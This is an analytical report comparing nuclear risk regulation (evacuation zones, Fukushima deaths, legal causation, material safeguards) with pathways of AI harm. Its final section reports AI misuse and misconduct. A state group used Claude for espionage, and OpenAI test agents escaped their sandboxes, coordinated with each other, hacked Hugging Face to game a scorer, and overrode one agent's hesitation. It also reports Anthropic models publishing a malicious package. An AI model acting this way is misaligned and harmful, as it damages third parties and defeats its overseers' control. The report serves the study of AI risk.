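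The NRC cites several decades of accident studies as evidence that the 1978 analysis was too pessimistic. It also argues that evacuation is dangerous, so officials should order it before taking measurements only in the most severe emergencies. International standards support a small area for these early evacuations, with the International Atomic Energy Agency recommending 3 to 5 kilometres for reactors above 1,000 megawatts of heat.

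In its proposal, the NRC reports that the distance calculated for doses below 25 rem can vary by kilometres. For a zone less than two miles in radius, the error could be as large as the zone itself. The agency concludes that nobody should treat 1 rem as an absolute limit on doses beyond the boundary. An applicant can use the figure to show that a plant needs no zone. If doses could exceed 1 rem, the applicant weighs the likelihood of the accidents and the need for a prompt response.

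That reading changes what the boundary means. The proposal would focus advance planning on the area where people could suffer early injury, and encourage officials to decide during the accident how to handle the risk of later cancers.

### The case for larger zones

In March 2011 the chairman of the NRC advised US citizens to leave the area within 50 miles of Fukushima. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, contrasts that advice with the 10-mile zones around US reactors in its *Briefing Paper on Emergency Preparedness at U.S. Nuclear Reactors*. It estimates that about 120 million Americans, a third of the population, live within 50 miles of a nuclear plant. A circle with a 50-mile radius has 25 times the area of one with a 10-mile radius, so most of the people similar advice would cover live where no detailed evacuation plan exists.

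The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2012) petitioned the NRC for larger zones, including a 100-mile zone for food. It argued that Chernobyl and Fukushima had affected a much larger area than the regulations provided for. It also asked for exercises that combine a nuclear accident with a natural disaster, like the earthquake and tsunami in Japan, because damaged roads can slow an evacuation. The NRC denied the petition in 2014.

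The agency's reply to this kind of criticism relies on the fourth consideration behind the 10-mile radius. Officials prepare actions in advance for the zone, and they can use the same staff, communications and monitoring to act farther out. The NRC repeats the point in its 2026 proposal, which would require plans to describe suitable actions within and beyond the zone.

The advice on Fukushima fits that reply, since officials looked beyond 10 miles when they thought it necessary. It is weak evidence about the dose people would have received at 50 miles, because officials gave it as a precaution while they knew little about the state of the reactors. It is better evidence that officials who lack information will choose a distance well beyond the one in their plans. It does not show whether an improvised evacuation would work at that distance around an American plant, and the critics reasonably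 argue that preparation makes evacuation easier. The reply would also be somewhat weaker if large reactors adopted the smaller zones, because officials would have much less detailed planning to build on. The area within 2 miles of a plant is about 13 square miles, compared with about 314 within 10 miles.

### Small doses to many people

Whether distance limits the harm depends on the kind of harm. Radiation kills within weeks only above a threshold dose, and near that threshold a small change in dose makes a large difference. *Fukushima and Emergency Planning* (2014) gives an example from the Reactor Safety Study. With minimal medical treatment, a whole-body exposure of 400 rads (about 400 rem for this kind of radiation) kills roughly 70% of people within 60 days, while 200 rads kills about 0.3%. Because halving the dose cuts the chance of death by a factor of more than 200, early deaths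 practically cease beyond a certain distance, and an analyst can draw that boundary on a map.

Radiation has no known threshold dose for causing cancer. Under the *linear no-threshold model*, the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. The total dose to a population, measured in person-rem, is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. A common estimate is five deaths for every 10,000 person-rem. By that estimate, 1 rem to each of 10,000 people causes five deaths, and so does 0.01 rem to each of a million people.

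The invented example shows what this does to a boundary. Suppose people live at the same density everywhere and the plume spreads over a wedge of land. Each successive mile of the wedge contains more people, in proportion to *d*, while each person's dose falls as *d*^1.5. The combined dose per mile therefore falls only as the square root of *d*. Adding it up gives

combined dose from 1 mile out to *D* miles ∝ √*D* − 1.

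The total is 2.2 in these units between 1 and 10 miles, and 6.8 between 10 and 100 miles. About three-quarters of the predicted cancers within 100 miles would therefore occur beyond 10 miles, although nobody there receives more than about a third of a rem. In a real accident, the total does not grow indefinitely with distance, because particles settle, rain washes them out and short-lived substances decay. Its limit depends on how much material is released, where people live and how they are exposed.

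Such a prediction is hard to check by counting cases. David Brenner, who directs Columbia University's Center for Radiological Research, explained in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, so a study of low doses has to find a very small increase over a very large background. If a million people each received a tenth of a rem, the model would predict about 50 extra deaths in a group where some 400,000 people would develop cancer anyway. The International Commission on Radiological Protection advises against using tiny doses to large populations to predict numbers of deaths, so the figure of 50 is better taken as a consequence of the model than as a forecast.

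The NRC has nevertheless kept the model, despite considerable pressure to drop it. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 told the agency to reconsider the model and to look specifically at fixed limits. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency considered setting a dose below which it would treat radiation as safe, but concluded that the scientific evidence did not support one. The agency's review between 2015 and 2021 had reached the same conclusion.

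The NRC proposes to drop the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already under the legal limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared that duty to an order to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit, Texas Public Radio reported. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, opposed the change in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). He agreed with the agency that risk is proportional to dose, and argued that dropping the duty would therefore expose workers and the public to more harm to save the industry money. The two men disagree about how much the industry should spend on reducing small risks, which the model does not determine.

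The radiation dose to any one person falls with distance from the release, which supports setting a boundary for early deaths. But some of the total harm may occur outside that boundary.

### Reactors closer to cities

A limit on the dose to one person at a boundary does not depend on how many people live beyond it. The 1962 siting rule in the Code of Federal Regulations makes some allowance for population, since a very large city may need to be farther from the reactor than the usual formula requires because of the total dose to its residents. For later applications, the regulations state a general preference for areas of low population density, though safety, environmental or economic factors can justify a denser site if it is well away from a very densely populated centre.

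The July 2026 proposal would go further by letting an applicant put a reactor in a more densely populated area, or even within a centre of more than about 25,000 residents, if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The NRC would weigh additional risks, such as a larger combined dose to the population or greater economic losses from an accident, against the advantages of the site, such as reusing equipment at a retired coal or gas plant. The dose limits at the boundaries would still apply.

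The proposal would also divide reactors into two tiers for the study of earthquakes, floods and other outside hazards. A reactor qualifies for the simpler requirements of Tier 1 if the dose at the edge of its exclusion area would stay below 25 rem in an unmitigated accident. The applicant has to assume that the safety controls fail, because one earthquake could disable them all at once. Every other reactor falls into Tier 2, including any for which the applicant has not calculated this dose.

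These changes were still proposals in November 2026. When the NRC issued them on 1 July, in a package of 17 measures, Nieh said the commission aimed to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency has since completed other parts of its overhaul, including new procedures for contested licensing hearings, published on 3 November according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC has promised guidance on comparing risks and benefits, but the proposal contains no method for deciding how much extra dose to a city a given saving from building there would justify.

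## Nuclear harm that depends on what people do

A dose calculation gives a figure in rem for a person at a given place. Officials then decide who must leave, residents decide whether to return, and a government decides how much land to clean. At Fukushima, these decisions shaped most of the harm counted so far. Nuclear material can also do harm far from any reactor if somebody steals it. Part of nuclear harm therefore depends on what people do too, and nuclear regulators have had decades to work out how to deal with it.

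### The official figures for Fukushima

In May 2012 about 160,000 people from Fukushima Prefecture were living as evacuees, 60,000 of them outside it, according to the prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* (2026). Some had not been ordered to leave but feared radiation, and others had lost their homes to the tsunami. By 1 May 2026 the number of evacuees had fallen to 22,625, but many of those no longer counted had settled elsewhere. About 18,000 people live in 11 municipalities that the authorities had evacuated, a fifth as many as before the disaster, according to Asia News Network's *Reopened municipalities in Japan's Fukushima lure new residents* (2026). Evacuation orders still apply in seven municipalities, according to Jiji Press' *26,000 People Still Evacuated 15 Years after Tohoku Triple Disaster* (2026).

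Japan keeps a separate count of *disaster-related deaths*. These are deaths that the authorities have recognised, under a 1973 law on condolence payments, as resulting from injuries that grew worse or from illness brought on by the physical strain of life as an evacuee. The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), the official tally to the end of 2025, lists 2,350 such deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, 2,112 of them among people aged 66 or over.

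The tally covers the whole disaster, so it does not separate people who fled the reactors from people who fled the tsunami. The timing of the deaths helps to distinguish the two groups. The tsunami killed far more people in the neighbouring prefectures of Miyagi and Iwate than in Fukushima, but nobody there had to stay away from home because of radiation.

| Prefecture | Disaster-related deaths | Within a year of the disaster | Later |
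|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | 2,350 | 1,411 | 939 (40%) |
| Miyagi | 932 | 908 | 24 (3%) |
| Iwate | 472 | 439 | 33 (7%) |

The geographic distribution of the deaths supports the same conclusion. About nine in ten of Fukushima's disaster-related deaths come from the twelve municipalities that had to be wholly or partly evacuated. Kawauchi, an inland village of about 3,000 people that the tsunami could not reach, recorded 105. The comparison is imperfect because local authorities decide which deaths qualify and may have applied different standards. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) mentions problems with certification. Still, different standards are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

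The official number of deaths from radiation is zero or one, depending on the source. UNSCEAR has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute directly to radiation. In 2018 Japan's health ministry accepted, for the purpose of compensation, that radiation had caused the fatal lung cancer of a man who had worked at the plant. Compensation requires a dose above a set level and a long enough delay between exposure and illness, but not proof of the cause.

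Radiation may still kill people whom nobody can identify. In its 2013 report UNSCEAR estimated the lifetime dose to the whole population of Japan at about 4.8 million person-rem. At five deaths for every 10,000 person-rem, the linear no-threshold model would turn that into

4,800,000 × 5 ÷ 10,000 = 2,400 deaths,

spread over many decades in a country where cancer kills more than 350,000 people a year. That is close to the number of disaster-related deaths, but the two figures are different kinds of evidence. Officials examined the 2,350 deaths one by one, while the 2,400 comes from multiplying tiny doses by a large population. UNSCEAR also lowered many of its dose estimates in its later report.

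In December 2023, the Japanese government revised its estimate of the cost to 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion at the time. This consisted of 9.2 trillion yen for compensation, 8 trillion for dismantling the reactors, 4 trillion for decontamination and 2.2 trillion for storing the contaminated soil.

### Why the dose calculation leaves most of this out

The number of people who had to leave their homes after the Fukushima accident depended on the government's dose limit as well as on how much caesium fell. In April 2011 the government ordered people out of areas beyond the original 20-kilometre zone where they might receive more than 2 rem in a year, and it later used the same figure in deciding when they could return. Soviet law after Chernobyl eventually required resettlement at about 0.5 rem a year. If Japan had used the Soviet figure, the same fallout would have displaced many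 more people for longer.

The harm also depends on how people evacuate. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that at least 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant had died by the end of March 2011 from complications of the evacuation. Knowing the source term exactly would not have been enough to predict those deaths, because they depended on whether there were enough buses, staff and places at other hospitals.

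A rough calculation shows when moving people does more harm than the radiation would. Each rem that a person avoids cuts that person's risk of fatal cancer by about 0.0005, according to the linear model. Moving people therefore saves lives on average only if

0.0005 × dose avoided, in rem > chance that the move is fatal.

The 2,350 deaths among 160,000 evacuees amount to a risk of death of about 0.015 per person, so the evacuation would have had to spare each person an average of about 30 rem to break even. UNSCEAR estimated that it spared adults up to about 5 rem. If the reactors accounted for only half the deaths, the break-even dose would still be about 15 rem.

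The officials deserve less blame than this arithmetic implies. They gave their first orders without knowing how large the release would become. Most of those who died were old, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would favour evacuation somewhat more. The arithmetic also doesn't separate the harm of leaving quickly from the harm of staying away for a long time. Only 381 of Fukushima's 2,350 deaths came in the first month, so an official who evacuates people for a week and then lets most of them return may avoid much of the harm.

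A petitioner asked the NRC to require that protective actions in an emergency be likely to do more good than harm. PRIA's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* (2025) gives the petitioner's own estimates, in which dislocation kills 12 times as many members of the public as radiation in one scenario and between 24 and 600 times as many in others. These estimates vary so widely that they poorly support any particular rule. The NRC accepted that studies link prolonged dislocation to extra deaths in vulnerable groups, and agreed to take up the issue when it revises its rules.

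American reviews of severe accidents estimate some losses that depend on what people do. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (1989) ruled that the NRC had to consider design changes that would make severe accidents less harmful, because it had never found the risk of such accidents remote and speculative. Analysts now compare the cost of a change with the losses it could be expected to prevent, which include the radiation dose to the population and the costs of evacuation, relocation, decontamination and abandoned property.

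The analyst has to enter into the computer program the doses at which people will leave and return. The program then calculates how many people would be moved under that rule and what it would cost. The result is therefore only as accurate as the analyst's assumption about what a future government will do. The standard method does not count deaths caused by the move itself.

### Fear of an accident

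US law also limits how far a licensing review must follow a chain of causes. Most disputes over this limit have arisen under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study and disclose the environmental effects of major decisions but does not dictate what they decide. This duty is separate from the NRC's safety finding under the Atomic Energy Act.

When one of Three Mile Island's two reactors partly melted in 1979, the other was shut down for refuelling, and the NRC kept it shut while it held hearings on a restart. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that restarting it would harm the mental health of people nearby and the stability of their communities. The NRC refused to consider the argument. An appeals court ruled that it had to, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People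 Against Nuclear Energy* (1983).

Justice Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, accepted that such harm could be real. His objection was to the way it came about:

1. The NRC allows the reactor to restart.
2. The restart creates a risk of an accident.
3. Residents become aware of the risk.
4. Their fear damages their health.

NEPA addresses changes to the physical environment, and the Court required "a reasonably close causal relationship" between such a change and the harm. It compared this to *proximate cause*, the rule in injury law that a person is not liable for everything that follows from their actions. The residents' fear came from the risk of an accident rather than from a physical change, so the Court held that NEPA did not cover it.

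The Court also reasoned that considering such harm would require agencies to acquire psychiatric expertise they had no other use for, and would leave them less time for the physical effects that Congress had in mind. Justice Brennan agreed with the result but wrote separately that psychological injury could count if it came from directly sensing a physical change. The Court excluded this harm because of its place in the causal chain, without deciding how large it was. The limit would not necessarily exclude harm from an evacuation that followed a real release, since the physical environment would by then have changed.

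### Attackers

Two appeals courts have disagreed about whether a review must cover terrorist attacks. This question is harder because an attack could cause the kind of physical release that the NRC already studies.

*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) concerned a store for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC had declined to study an attack on it, for four reasons:

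- An attack is too far removed from the expected results of granting a licence.
- Nobody can determine how likely an attack is, so an analysis would mean little.
- NEPA does not require an analysis of the worst case.
- A public review is the wrong place for sensitive security information.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four. It found that the NRC was inconsistent in calling attacks remote and speculative while requiring plants to prepare for them. It also held that the agency could study a possibility without quantifying it, and could do the study while keeping sensitive information secret.

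In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), the state wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek reactor before renewing its licence. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled against the state. The judges reasoned that an attack would succeed only if a criminal carried it out and every government agency responsible for preventing it failed, and that these events broke the causal chain between the licence and the harm. As a second ground, their opinion, as reproduced by the Environmental Law Reporter (2011), cites a general study in which the NRC found the risk from sabotage small and already covered by its analysis of severe accidents that start inside the plant.

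That second ground is more useful to a regulator. If saboteurs can do no more than melt the core and breach the containment, the accident analysis already describes the consequences, but the likelihood remains unknown. In the 1989 case, the Third Circuit let the NRC leave sabotage out of its review because nobody had offered a workable way to estimate the risk.

The Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement, and the NRC chose to follow the Ninth Circuit only for plants in that court's territory. The agency then had to study an attack at Diablo Canyon. Its staff assumed several kinds of attack on the storage casks without assigning them probabilities. They estimated in 2007 that even in the worst attack they considered plausible, the nearest resident would probably receive less than 5 rem. The Ninth Circuit let the result stand in 2011.

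The staff could apply consequence analysis to a deliberate human act because an attacker can release only what the casks hold, and because fuel that has cooled for years no longer gives off enough heat to drive much of its contents into the air. They had to decide which attacks to treat as plausible, but they did not have to predict what any person would do.

The NRC makes a similar choice in its safety rules. It defines a *design-basis threat*, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons, vehicles and possible help from an insider. It keeps the details secret. Since 1967 the rules have also excused applicants from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, so reactor owners may leave those attacks to the armed forces.

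### The 2026 proposal on remote effects

The NRC published a proposal to rewrite its environmental rules on 7 July 2026. Its new definition of "effects" would narrow reviews in two ways. First, reviews would cover only harm that the agency has legal power to address, for example by refusing a licence or attaching conditions. For most licences this means radiological harm and threats to security. Reviews would leave out dust, noise and ordinary water pollution from building a reactor, even where the licence directly caused them. Second, the draft says reviewers should "generally" leave out harm that is distant in time or place, or that is "the product of a lengthy causal chain" (quoted in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), by the Attorneys General of Washington, California and other states).

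The law firm Holland & Knight explains in Mondaq (2026) that it would no longer be enough to show that the harm would not have happened without the licence. The NRC relies on two Supreme Court decisions for this change. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Court held that an agency with no power to keep Mexican trucks out of the country did not have to study their exhaust. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it held that an agency reviewing a new railway in Utah did not have to study the oil wells and refineries that the railway would serve.

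Fourteen state attorneys general and Harris County, Texas, object that the oil wells were separate projects under other authorities, whereas the NRC licenses the reactor itself. They also point out that in *Seven County* the Court accepted that a review may have to cover effects that appear later or farther away, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. I think the second point is the stronger argument against a limit based on distance and time. Lawyers at Womble Bond Dickinson expect the limit based on legal power to be a central issue in court, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*.

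A more recent case gives the NRC some support. On 21 July, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., deferred to the agency's decision not to spend more effort on how climate change might affect severe accidents, as the law firm K&L Gates notes in the National Law Review (2026).

A review would still centre on radiation from an accident. It is less clear whether it would cover the kind of harm seen at Fukushima. When an elderly evacuee dies three years after leaving home, the causes include a release, a government order, a move and a slow decline in health. This chain starts with radiation, but an applicant could reasonably call it lengthy. It could also be unclear whether a review would cover cancers that appear decades later and far from the plant.

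The period for comments closed on 21 August 2026. No final rule appears to have followed by November, so the existing rules still apply.

### Guarding an ingredient

Unlike a reactor accident, which happens at the reactor, a bomb made from stolen plutonium could explode anywhere. Regulators therefore try to keep plutonium where it belongs and to find out quickly if any goes missing. They do not draw an emergency zone around a plutonium store to show where such a bomb might explode.

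The IAEA's standard agreement with member states addresses the risk that governments might divert nuclear material from civilian use. It aims at "timely detection" of the diversion of a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The time allowed for detection depends on how much work the material needs before it could go into a bomb.

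| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from used fuel | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium, still in used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Inspectors check a plant's books in much the same way as an auditor checks a warehouse. Over a given period,

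missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The balance is rarely exactly zero, because no measurement is perfect. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the uncertainty in its annual balance is 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors used only the annual balance and accepted one false alarm in every 20 years without a diversion, they could catch 19 diversions in 20 only if the losses were at least about 3.3 times the uncertainty, which is 264 kg or 33 significant quantities. Inspectors therefore take stock more often and also use cameras and seals. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up as dust and residue inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant, where the operator could not measure it accurately.

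The thresholds and the detection goals are both open to dispute. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the IAEA's significant quantity, which allows for material lost in manufacture. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer could build a bomb with far less, and that the threshold should be 1 kg. The IAEA estimates that a state needs only 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, so an inspection system that takes a month to detect missing plutonium could raise the alarm too late.

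Protection against thieves uses smaller amounts. US rules put weapons-usable material into categories by means of a weighted sum:

formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of plutonium + grams of uranium-233),

where only uranium enriched to 20% or more counts. At 5,000 formula grams, which 2 kg of plutonium would reach, a site falls into Category I and needs the strictest protection, including armed guards. Smaller amounts fall into Categories II and III, with lighter requirements.

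None of these rules includes an estimate of how many people a bomb would kill. Physics sets an upper limit on the explosion. If every atom in 8 kg of plutonium split, the energy would equal roughly 140,000 tonnes of TNT, about seven times the Nagasaki explosion. But the number of deaths would depend on whether the person holding the bomb set it off in a city or a desert. The 8 kg figure is the same in either case because it rests on a judgement that a single nuclear explosion would be unacceptable anywhere. Regulators can therefore concentrate on the material. This method works because weapons need rare materials that are hard to make and can be weighed.

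For other radioactive materials, the IAEA does calculate what misuse could do. It estimates how much of a substance could cause severe injury if somebody carried it in a hand or pocket, stayed in a room with it, or scattered it. For caesium-137, the amount is 0.1 terabecquerels (TBq; 1,000 TBq is 1 PBq). The IAEA ranks sealed sources, such as those in hospital machines, by how far they exceed the amount for their substance, and recommends stricter security for higher-ranked ones.

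An accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 shows the limits of such a calculation. Two men took a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic and sold it to a scrapyard. The scrapyard's owner was fascinated by the blue glow of the powder inside and shared the powder with family and friends. Four people died, 249 were contaminated, and the authorities examined about 112,000. The source held about 51 TBq of caesium-137, which is about 500 times the amount the IAEA classes as dangerous but only about a two-hundredth of the caesium-137 that Fukushima released to the air. An analyst could have foreseen that handling the source might be fatal, but not how many people would handle it, because that depended on who found it and whom they showed it to.

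### What remains of the contrast

Harm from AI is not impossible to calculate just because it depends on what people do. At Diablo Canyon, the NRC's staff analysed an attack without predicting the attacker, because they knew what the casks contained and how much could escape. Premise 4 of the argument that AI is different therefore has to rest on the claim that nothing in a model sets a comparable limit on harm. If the premise rests on that claim, the number of human decisions along the way matters much less.

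Nuclear regulators mostly do not calculate the part of the harm that depends on what people do. Instead, they fix assumptions about attackers and evacuees, stop following the chain of events at a point set by law, or guard the material. So step 5's unstated premise, that a nuclear licence rests on the dose calculation, is only partly true.

An AI authority would be wrong to borrow the legal cut-off. A nuclear review that ignores every long chain of causes can still examine reactor accidents. But if a model helps someone plan an attack, the harm comes only after that person has obtained materials, avoided the police and carried out the plan. A review that excluded "the product of a lengthy causal chain" would therefore exclude much of the harm that people want an AI licence to prevent. Controlling an ingredient is more promising, if there is one that a would-be attacker needs and a regulator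 can count.

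## The routes by which AI harm reaches people

An attack on the fuel store at Diablo Canyon could harm the neighbours only through the air. An AI model can do harm through a spy who uses it, a voter who talks to it, or a stranger's server that it breaks into. A regulator assessing what a model could do has to trace each of these pathways separately, and many of the steps involve people who have never dealt with the model's developer.

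### Diffuse, human-mediated and system-mediated

The usual claim that AI harm is human-mediated counts organisations and computer systems as intermediaries along with people. It is more useful to keep people and software apart, because a government can deter or punish a person, while an engineer can inspect and repair a program. That gives three properties:

- Harm is *diffuse* when it falls on many victims in many places.
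- Harm is *human-mediated* when a person's choice is a link between the hazard and the harm.
- Harm is *system-mediated* when connected software carries it.

Each route can occur without the others. Fallout from Chernobyl drifted across much of Europe and irradiated people from the ground and the air. The harm was diffuse, but nobody chose to expose them and no software was involved. If a man eats a poisonous mushroom because a chatbot on his laptop misidentified it, the harm depends on his choice and affects only him. If a faulty update reaches a hospital pump and changes one patient's dose, connected software has harmed a single person without anyone deciding anything in between.

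A model's output does nothing until a person acts on it or a machine runs it, so any harm from that output has an intermediary. A regulator benefits more from knowing who or what the intermediary is, and how much of the damage depends on it, than from knowing that one exists.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries to trace such chains from features of an AI system to effects that "diffuse through societal systems". They also explain why the method is hard to apply to AI. An engineer can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers, find out how often each fails, and combine the figures. A neural network does not divide into parts in this way, and a capable AI system can fail in ways that the assessor's diagram left out.

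### A spy with an AI agent

An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions on computers as well as answer questions. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using its Claude model as an agent for espionage. The group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

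The work alternated between people and the model:

1. People chose a target and set Claude to work, hiding the purpose from it.
2. Claude examined the target's systems and looked for weaknesses.
3. A person read the findings and approved the intrusion.
4. Claude entered the systems and sorted the data there by its value to a spy.
5. A person decided which data to take.
6. The group then seems to have handed its access to other teams.

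Claude mainly supplied labour, and Anthropic estimates that it did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Most of the tools were standard ones that security testers use, so the operator gained speed and scale more than secret knowledge.

The share of the work people did is a poor guide to how much the harm depended on them. Although the operator's involvement took only a few minutes, withholding approval at the third step would have prevented the intrusion. The espionage campaign was human-mediated because people wanted the result and authorised each serious step towards it.

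The damage depended partly on the strength of each target's defences. These may have held in most cases, but Anthropic can see only how people use Claude and could have missed intrusions that the group completed by other means. Claude's unreliability also mattered. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The largest unknown is what the group did with the data. Anthropic gives no estimate of the loss, and the value of stolen secrets depends on decisions that a foreign government may make years later.

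Anthropic intervened partway through. Over ten days it mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It could do this because the group was using the company's own service. If the spies had been running a copy of a published model on their own machines, no developer could have cut off their access by banning accounts.

### A conversation that changes somebody's mind

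When an AI persuades someone, that person is the intermediary and may also be the victim. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly current models can influence people. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, other participants chatted about something unrelated to politics.

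The researchers recruited skilled humans and gave them considerable help. Some were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and others were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

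| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 points |

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The size of the effect therefore depended on how the researchers set up the product, as well as on the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes the general point that a frontier system's capabilities vary with its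 instructions, its tools and the other systems it works with.

People whose answers shift on a scale may not act differently, but the last experiment tested behaviour directly. In that experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

Nothing in these experiments was harmful. Persuasion leads to harm only if somebody chooses a damaging message and gets it to people who are willing to talk and who then act on their new opinion, for example by voting differently or sending money to a fraudster. The participants had agreed to hold a conversation, whereas a voter can ignore a message from a campaign. A rival campaign may also use AI, in which case the effects could largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues establish how persuasive a model can be in a conversation, but most of the damage would depend on how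 many conversations take place and what people do afterwards.

This harm would be diffuse and hard to attribute to anyone. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. An investigator could detect a difference of that size across a large group but could not identify which individuals changed their minds because the persuader was an AI, just as a doctor cannot identify which cancers a small dose of radiation caused.

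### Agents that nobody sent

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to download. On 16 July 2026 it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure, and that the company did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said publicly that the agents involved were its own.

The agents had been taking a test of how well models can break into software, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without many of the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898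 tasks, and some tasks turned out to have no solution. When the agents got stuck, they looked for ways to cheat.

Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

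According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one server, they had administrator-level access in several of the company's clusters (groups of linked servers). They also got into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and used somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

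The known harm was modest considering how far the intruders got. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. According to the company's later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace passwords and keys, and bring in outside investigators.

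Security weaknesses at Hugging Face, and passwords that some of its users had left in public view, determined how far the agents could go. Their aim strongly influenced what they did once inside. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On 13 July the agents altered one of the company's private collections of code and proposed adding the change to the main version, but it never reached the live service. Agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done much more damage, so a regulator who looked only at the damage done would underestimate the danger.

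The agents also influenced one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another posted a go-ahead on the shared message board, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A developer that tested a single agent in isolation could have missed this influence.

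### A package that other computers run

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

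A package is a bundle of ready-made code. Programmers rarely write all their code themselves, so their computers fetch packages from public libraries, often automatically, and run them. In this pathway, the model supplies a package containing harmful code, the library distributes it, and other people's computers download and run it. The owners of those computers may have chosen to use the package without knowing about the harmful code.

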